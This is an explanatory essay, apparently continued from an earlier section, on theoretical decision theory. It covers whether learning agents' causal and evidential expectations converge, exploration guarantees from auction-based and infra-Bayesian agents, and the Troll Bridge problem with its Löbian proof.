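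Together, these requirements guarantee good payoffs. Suppose the doubtful action yields at least 8 whenever the agent takes it, and one hypothesis always recommends it and promises 8. No test can count against this hypothesis, so the agent may reject it only finitely often, and from some round on the agent's estimate must be at least 8. Since the agent can't overestimate its rewards on average, it must earn at least 8 per round in the long run. Oesterheld and colleagues prove similar guarantees for random payoffs with a known average, and for payoffs that are fixed but too hard for the agent to predict, such as remote digits of π.

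In their auction, which meets both requirements, each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less, and the winning bid becomes the agent's estimate. If a hypothesis promises more than this estimate infinitely often, it must win, and the agent must test it, infinitely often. Suppose instead that it won only finitely many auctions. After its last win, its allowance would keep adding to its wealth until it could afford any possible promise. The next time it promised more than the estimate, it would bid its full promise and win, contradicting the assumption that it had already won for the last time.

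This proves that the agent explores, but it does so because it is required to, not because information is valuable, so the theory has no discount factor. The designer determines how soon the agent tests a hypothesis by setting the allowances. Suppose only the tenth hypothesis recommends the doubtful action, and rewards again run from 0 to 1, so that the safe action gives 0.5. To win an auction, the tenth hypothesis needs wealth above 0.5. With the allowances described earlier, it receives 1/100 of 1/n in round n and would need about 3 × 10²¹ rounds. Oesterheld and colleagues also permit larger allowances, and if 1/√n replaced 1/n, it would need fewer than 700 rounds. However, the agent could then overestimate its rewards by up to 0.003 per round over a million rounds, instead of 0.00002.

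The theory covers Newcomb's problem, which Demski expected to have to exclude. With a perfect predictor, one-boxing always yields $10, so a hypothesis that recommends one-boxing and predicts $10 is always right, and the agent learns to one-box. Beliefs about what two-boxing would have paid can't prevent this, because the theory leaves the payoffs of untaken actions undefined by design. For the same reason, the theory can't be used to prove Demski's conjecture.

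The agent also needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it tests. Otherwise, a hypothesis could calculate the agent's choice in every round, recommend a different option and predict the maximum reward for it, and the agent would never test the hypothesis. Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that one could build their kind of agent from a logical inductor that randomizes some of its choices. This would bring their result closer to the agents Demski has in mind, but he wants to avoid randomization.

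### What follows if the expectations agree

Appel's result in *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018) uses both expectations. It concerns asymptotic decision theory (ADT), a method for agents built on logical inductors. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses about how its payoff depends on its actions. A "reality filter" removes the hypotheses that don't fit the payoffs the agent receives. From the rest, the agent picks the hypothesis under which it could earn the most and takes the best action under that hypothesis.

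The reality filter alone is not enough in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose each gets 5 if both swerve and −15 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0 and the other gets 10. The agent plays against an exact copy of itself, so both always make the same move and the agent should swerve.

Under one hypothesis, which is correct, the copy always makes the same move as the agent, so the agent can earn at most 5. Under a "delusional" hypothesis, the copy's move is independent of the agent's. If the agent goes straight with probability q, the copy does too, so going straight is worth 10(1 − q) − 15q under the delusional hypothesis. This is more than 5 while q is below 0.2, so the agent goes straight more and more often until q reaches 0.2. It then crashes in one of every five rounds and averages 0.8 × 5 − 0.2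 × 15 = 1.

At that point, the delusional hypothesis gives going straight a counterfactual expectation of 5, while its evidential expectation is −15. Appel therefore adds another filter, which multiplies the gap between the two expectations by the probability that the agent uses the hypothesis, and removes the hypothesis unless the product shrinks to zero. Here the product is 0.2 × 20 = 4, so the filter removes the delusional hypothesis.

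Because the filter multiplies the gap by the probability, it lets through any hypothesis the agent almost never uses, however large the gap. Demski's bet is similar, since it is worth little when the action is rare. But if a rarely used hypothesis offers a higher payoff than the others, the agent can start using it more often, and the filter can then remove it if its gap is large. Like the auction, this produces exploration without calculating the value of information.

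Appel proves that with both filters, the agent's average regret per round falls to zero. Regret is measured against an agent that always takes the best action according to the true hypothesis. The proof requires that the true hypothesis is on the list and passes both filters, and that the agent's predictions of its payoffs and of the best action under the true hypothesis become accurate on average. The theorem therefore assumes that the two expectations agree under the true hypothesis, whereas Demski wants to show that learning makes them agree.

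Appel could not extend the proof to a growing list of hypotheses. The largest obstacle is guaranteeing that the true hypothesis passes the reality filter, which might take longer than any program could calculate.

The post also warns that relying on conditional bets is dangerous because a wealthy trader can bet that the payoff will be low if the agent uses a certain hypothesis. The agent then avoids the hypothesis, so the trader gets its money back and can repeat the bet forever. Demski's proposal to refund bets on untaken actions seems to have the same weakness, since a pessimistic trader could keep the evidential expectation of an action low without risking a loss.

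### Planning against the worst case

Kosoy and Appel's theory of infra-Bayesianism offers another substitute for the true hypothesis. Each of its hypotheses allows a set of probabilities, and the agent judges a plan by the worst expected payoff within that set. One hypothesis might be only that the doubtful action's payoff averages at least 8 in every round. This is still true if the average drifts between 8 and 9 in a pattern too complicated for the agent to represent. An agent that learns this hypothesis can count on an average of at least 8 from the action.

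In the comments on *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Kosoy told Demski that something like the absence of traps is clearly enough for learning in this setting. Her simplest example is a problem divided into episodes that each start afresh, so mistakes don't carry over. The agent treats each of finitely many hypotheses as an arm of a bandit. In each episode it follows the plan that one hypothesis recommends, and a standard bandit algorithm called Exp3 learns which plans give high rewards. Because Exp3 chooses at random, the example shows that learning is possible, but not that the value of information would make an agent explore. A more general theorem, like the one for patient Bayesians, is that infra-Bayesian agents with optimal policies learn any learnable list of hypotheses to which they give positive credence.

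Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, prove how quickly such learning can happen. They measure regret against the best payoff that a true hypothesis guarantees, and they allow the environment to respond to the agent's past actions. For problems divided into episodes with finitely many states and actions, they show that total regret can be limited to growing about as fast as the square root of the number of episodes. The best previous bound grew as the two-thirds power. With a hundred times as many episodes, the new bound on average regret falls to a tenth of its value, while the previous bound falls to about a fifth.

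Their algorithm estimates the effects of actions with a prediction market that has one bettor for each hypothesis. It sets prices so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant. If the prices kept contradicting a true hypothesis, its bettor would eventually own more than the total wealth, which is impossible, so the errors must eventually disappear. Another bettor profits whenever the market overestimates rewards. The algorithm then selects a mixture of actions that should either earn nearly as much as possible or reveal which hypotheses are wrong.

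Appel and Kosoy's rule is more selective than forced exploration, but they designed it to limit worst-case regret. It doesn't calculate whether a trial is worthwhile given the agent's own credences and discount factor. They also don't claim that the algorithm is fast enough to be practical.

Planning for the worst case can even prevent exploration. In one 2026 experiment by Aryal and colleagues, one option succeeded between 30% and 70% of the time and another between 40% and 80%. The success rates could change every round, perhaps to mislead the agent, so the agent did not use past results to predict future ones. It compared the worst cases, 30% and 40%, and always took the second option. An agent that viewed the doubtful action in this way would compare that action's worst case, 3, with the safe 5 and never try it, however patient it was. Infra-Bayesian agents can learn which of their hypotheses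 is true, but they have no reason to investigate uncertainty that, according to a hypothesis, cannot be resolved.

### The missing proof

A proof of the conjecture would have to combine properties that these results establish only separately. The theorem for patient Bayesians derives exploration from the value of information, but its agents have unlimited reasoning power and it doesn't track the gap between causal and evidential expectations. Like Demski's agent, Oesterheld and colleagues' agent and Appel's 2018 agent can be unsure what they will do because their calculations are unfinished. But those two explore because of how their designers built them, and only Appel's compares the two expectations.

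A proof would first have to show that a logical inductor's credence in the evidential number never falls too low to justify a trial. This could fail in the repeated Newcomb problem, where the trader with the logical hypothesis may never gain influence in the market. The proof would also have to show that trials still make the two expectations converge as they become rarer over time. Demski thinks this probably holds when the action's probabilities sum to infinity, but he has not proved it. A commenter on his post later outlined a theory of counterfactuals that might suit his agents, but noted that this theory had no learning theory.

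The theorem would also have to be weaker than the original conjecture. It could show convergence only for gaps that might change the agent's choice. Because of the lasting errors that Kaji and colleagues found, it couldn't show in general that every sufficiently patient agent learns the truth. It could still show that the payoff lost to such errors approaches zero as patience increases.

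## Should agents simply assume that the two expectations are equal?

If learning would make the two expectations equal, an agent could assume they are equal from the start. In his April 2021 comment, Demski wrote that he was tempted to build this assumption into the agent's prior, on the principle that a prior should not include possibilities that we know enough evidence would rule out.

Bayes' rule supports this principle when the agent expects to get the evidence, because a hypothesis whose credence is sure to end at zero should already have credence zero. But an agent that is shortsighted or fears a trap doesn't expect to collect the evidence. Demski therefore calls the belief that the two expectations differ "potentially rational but never defensible". An agent may have good reason not to test the belief, but Demski thinks no well-informed agent would hold it. Causal decision theorists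 would dispute this, since no payoff in a repeated Newcomb problem refutes the physical hypothesis.

Assuming that the two expectations are equal doesn't determine their value. In the running example, both expectations for the doubtful action could be 3, or both could be 8. The simplest way to guarantee equality is to calculate the counterfactual expectation from the evidential one. The agent would then expect 8 from the doubtful action and take it at once. Demski rejects this method because of a problem called Troll Bridge.

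### The troll's rule

An agent wants to cross a bridge. Crossing safely is worth 10, and taking a worse route through the stream is worth 0. A troll blows up the bridge, for a payoff of −10, if and only if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". Demski's *Troll Bridge* credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. They began in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* as a purely mathematical argument against deriving counterfactuals from proof lengths.

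Suppose the agent picks the action with the higher evidential expectation, and doesn't cross if the two are tied. But if it ever gives crossing a probability of zero, which would leave the evidential expectation of crossing undefined, it crosses. This exception is a version of the chicken rule, and the troll counts it as dumb to cross for this reason. The agent also gives zero probability to anything it can disprove.

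The argument depends on Löb's theorem: if a logical system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement.

Let X be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The proof then has seven steps:

1. Suppose the agent can prove X.
2. Suppose also that it crosses.
3. Because the agent respects logic, its evidential expectation for crossing is −10, unless it gives crossing a probability of zero. Not crossing is worth 0, so it can't have crossed because crossing looked better.
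4. It must therefore have crossed because of the chicken rule.
5. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. So if X is provable, X is true. The agent can work through steps 1 to 5 itself, so it can prove this.
7. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove X.

The agent now expects −10 from crossing and refuses. If its logic is consistent, the troll would have had no reason to act. The chicken rule applies only when the agent is certain it won't cross, and a consistent agent never reaches that certainty, because it would then cross and prove itself wrong.

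(One commenter noticed that Demski's first version of the proof applied Löb's theorem inside a temporary assumption, which is not valid in general. Making the two suppositions in the order above avoids the problem.)

### Why the refusal is a mistake

The agent can't be sure that its logic is consistent, so some caution is reasonable. If it thought there was a 1% chance of an explosion, crossing would be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. But the proof makes it certain of the explosion, whatever it believed before. It would refuse even if an explosion lost it only 0.000001, although crossing would then be worthwhile at a 99.9999% risk.

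A troll that punishes only exploration, as in the earlier example, is less of a problem because a learner that starts out believing crossing is good gets across. In Troll Bridge, the agent refuses to cross no matter what it believes at the start.

In Troll Bridge, crossing is a sign that something has gone wrong inside the agent, just as going right is in Appel's cosmic-ray example. But cosmic rays do cause most of the right turns in Appel's example, whereas the Troll Bridge agent's only reason to expect disaster is a proof that works because the agent would accept it. Demski compares this to a chess player who sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves. The player reasons that only poor players put their queen in danger, that a poor player would bungle the remaining moves, and that the sacrifice would therefore fail.

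A commenter defended the refusal to cross. An agent that acts only on proofs would have to prove that crossing is safe, which means proving its own logic consistent, and only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency. Demski agrees that such an agent can't be expected to cross, since it can't weigh risks, but he doesn't accept this excuse for an agent that uses probabilities.

Experience doesn't necessarily help. Demski describes an exploring agent built on a logical inductor that may cross for a long time, usually collecting 10, and then stop when it finds the proof. He doesn't give the derivation. *Passing Troll Bridge* reaches a similar but more tentative conclusion. It says that an inductor that assigns probability 100% to a statement as soon as it proves it probably ends up failing, and that a standard inductor appears able to fail too.

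An agent whose beliefs follow proofs only loosely might escape. Demski considers this an unprincipled exception, because following proofs more closely normally improves an agent's beliefs and makes it harder to exploit. Another reader suggested that the agent could stop thinking before it finds the proof. Demski replied that the proof is short, so an agent that stops before finding it won't have thought long enough to have reasonable beliefs about anything else.

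### Where the proof breaks

The proof fails if the agent chooses by counterfactual expectations that it doesn't calculate from its evidential ones. Suppose both kinds of expectation happen to be 10 for crossing and 0 for not crossing. Demski's bookmaker then has no gap to exploit.

Now suppose again that the agent can prove X. Its evidential expectation for crossing would fall to −10, but its counterfactual expectation could stay at 10. The two agents differ from that point on:

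| | Uses evidential expectations | Keeps counterfactual expectations separate |
|---|---|---|
| Value of crossing, supposing X is provable | −10 | 10 |
| Why it would cross | The chicken rule | Crossing looks best |
| What the troll would do | Blow up the bridge | Nothing |
| Would X be true if it were provable? | Yes | No |
| Actual choice and payoff | Refuses, 0 | Crosses, 10 |

For the second agent, step 4 fails, so Löb's theorem can't be applied and the argument no longer proves X. The evidential expectation can therefore also remain at 10. The two expectations differ only under a supposition that never comes true.

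The drawback is that even if such an agent proved that crossing leads to −10, it could still expect 10 from crossing. When a reader objected, Demski replied that this was "precisely the sacrifice I'm making in order to solve Troll Bridge". He thinks any solution needs a similar sacrifice, because an agent whose expectations always follow such proofs will refuse to cross.

The troll could instead blow up the bridge whenever the two expectations differ. Demski answers that this troll would punish everyone who doesn't reason evidentially, while evidential reasoners don't cross anyway. Nobody could get across, so refusing to cross would no longer be a mistake.

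### Equality as something to learn

Demski's compromise in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* is that the two expectations should agree in situations the agent actually meets, but need not agree in every hypothetical one. He compares the task to finding the axioms of probability, which limit how a person's beliefs fit together without dictating what to believe. The rules for counterfactuals would have to meet two requirements:

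- They must be strict enough that the counterfactual and evidential expectations approach each other as the agent learns, at least when it gets good feedback.
- They must not make the two equal at all times. In particular, a proof that crossing leads to disaster must not by itself settle what the agent counterfactually expects from crossing.

He calls this "restrictive" counterfactual decision theory. He rejects the "permissive" theory, which requires little more than that a counterfactual be correct when its condition is met, and so lets an agent two-box in Newcomb's problem forever.

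The compromise depends on the agent learning from taking the action. Demski sees the argument for repeated trials as a second safeguard against Troll Bridge, because an agent that refuses to cross never observes what happens when it does. If a patient agent that fears no trap keeps testing any lasting disagreement, it can't go on refusing while its two expectations differ. This would also rule out other arguments of the same kind, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

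Suppose an explosion reduces the agent's utility by 10 in one round and does no lasting harm. By the earlier formula for a trial, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 should try crossing if it has a credence of about 1% that crossing always yields 10 rather than −10. But an agent that bases its counterfactual beliefs on the proof has a credence of zero, so it won't cross however patient it is. Both its expectations are −10, which leaves no disagreement to test. The safeguard therefore works only for an agent that already keeps the two calculations separate.

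The trial must also be deliberate. In Demski's version for exploring agents, the troll treats random exploration as a dumb reason to cross, so every random crossing ends in an explosion and seems to confirm the agent's fear. The troll accepts a crossing if the agent crosses because it looks best by some kind of expectation, so he should leave an agent alone if it crosses because the information is worth the risk.

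### A troll for every system

A commenter on the 2021 post doubted that separating the calculations was enough. Suppose the agent gets its counterfactual expectations from some system of reasoning, and the troll blows up the bridge if that system is inconsistent. If the system can be used to reason about its own proofs, as ordinary logic can, the argument can be repeated inside it. If the system lacks an ability the argument needs, the commenter asked, why not use a logic without that ability for everything?

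Demski answered that the argument fails if the rules for counterfactuals are weak enough, and he intends them to be very weak. But he agreed that there is a serious concern, which is that a system without built-in logic could learn to reason logically and then become vulnerable. In an agent built on a market, the wrong initial distribution of wealth among the traders could have the same effect. He said he was defining rationality broadly enough to *permit* crossing, and had no proposal for showing that refusing to cross is irrational.

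The commenter also argued that Demski had put the answer into the agent's starting beliefs. An agent that is confident of getting 10 from crossing crosses, gets 10 and confirms its belief. But an agent that is confident of getting −10 never crosses, and it is right too, because it could cross only against its own judgment and the troll would punish that. The two expectations are equal for both agents, so requiring equality doesn't favor either one. Demski did not answer this in the discussion. His argument for trials could help the second agent only if it had some doubt, since even a 1% credence in the better outcome could give it a good reason to cross.

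### Do guarantees only restate the prior?

Demski hopes that a theorem about learning will eventually settle such cases. A theorem showing that agents of a certain kind do well in a wide range of problems would also rule out their failing badly on any paradox in that range. The same commenter was skeptical of such theorems, arguing that any way of forming subjective beliefs is optimal by the standard of its own prior. If a guarantee required behavior that was worse according to the prior, a committed Bayesian would give up the guarantee.

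Demski replied that this describes poor optimality results, and agreed that many exist. One of his examples is AIXI, the idealized agent that a dogmatic prior can paralyse. AIXI takes the action that is best according to its own beliefs, but this guarantees almost nothing about the reward it actually gets. He contrasted this with Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that never does much worse than any predictor a computer could run. He also cited the infra-Bayesian guarantees.

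Such guarantees still depend on which hypotheses the agent considers, but the agent doesn't have to think the true one is likely. The same is true of the theorem for patient Bayesians, which doesn't cover an agent that assigns zero credence to crossing successfully.

### What Demski has not built

*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* acknowledges that Demski had not yet constructed a concrete way out of Troll Bridge. The agent whose expectations are 10 and 0 shows that an agent can have equal causal and evidential expectations and still cross, but he simply assigned it those numbers. He suggested adding axioms for counterfactuals or using refundable conditional bets, but left both ideas unfinished. He thinks the bets could work even with a chicken rule, since an agent that crosses might have done so for a good reason, namely that the bets favored crossing.

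He also hoped to compare the permissive and restrictive theories by asking whether an agent that follows each theory would choose to keep it. He expected a permissive agent that foresees Newcomblike problems to rewrite its decision rule, and a restrictive agent to have less reason to do so. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch basic results about when agents preserve their own properties over time. The results cover agents that maximize expected utility under several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before making its observations. The 2021 post had set updateless problems aside as a separate topic that none of its proposals would solve.
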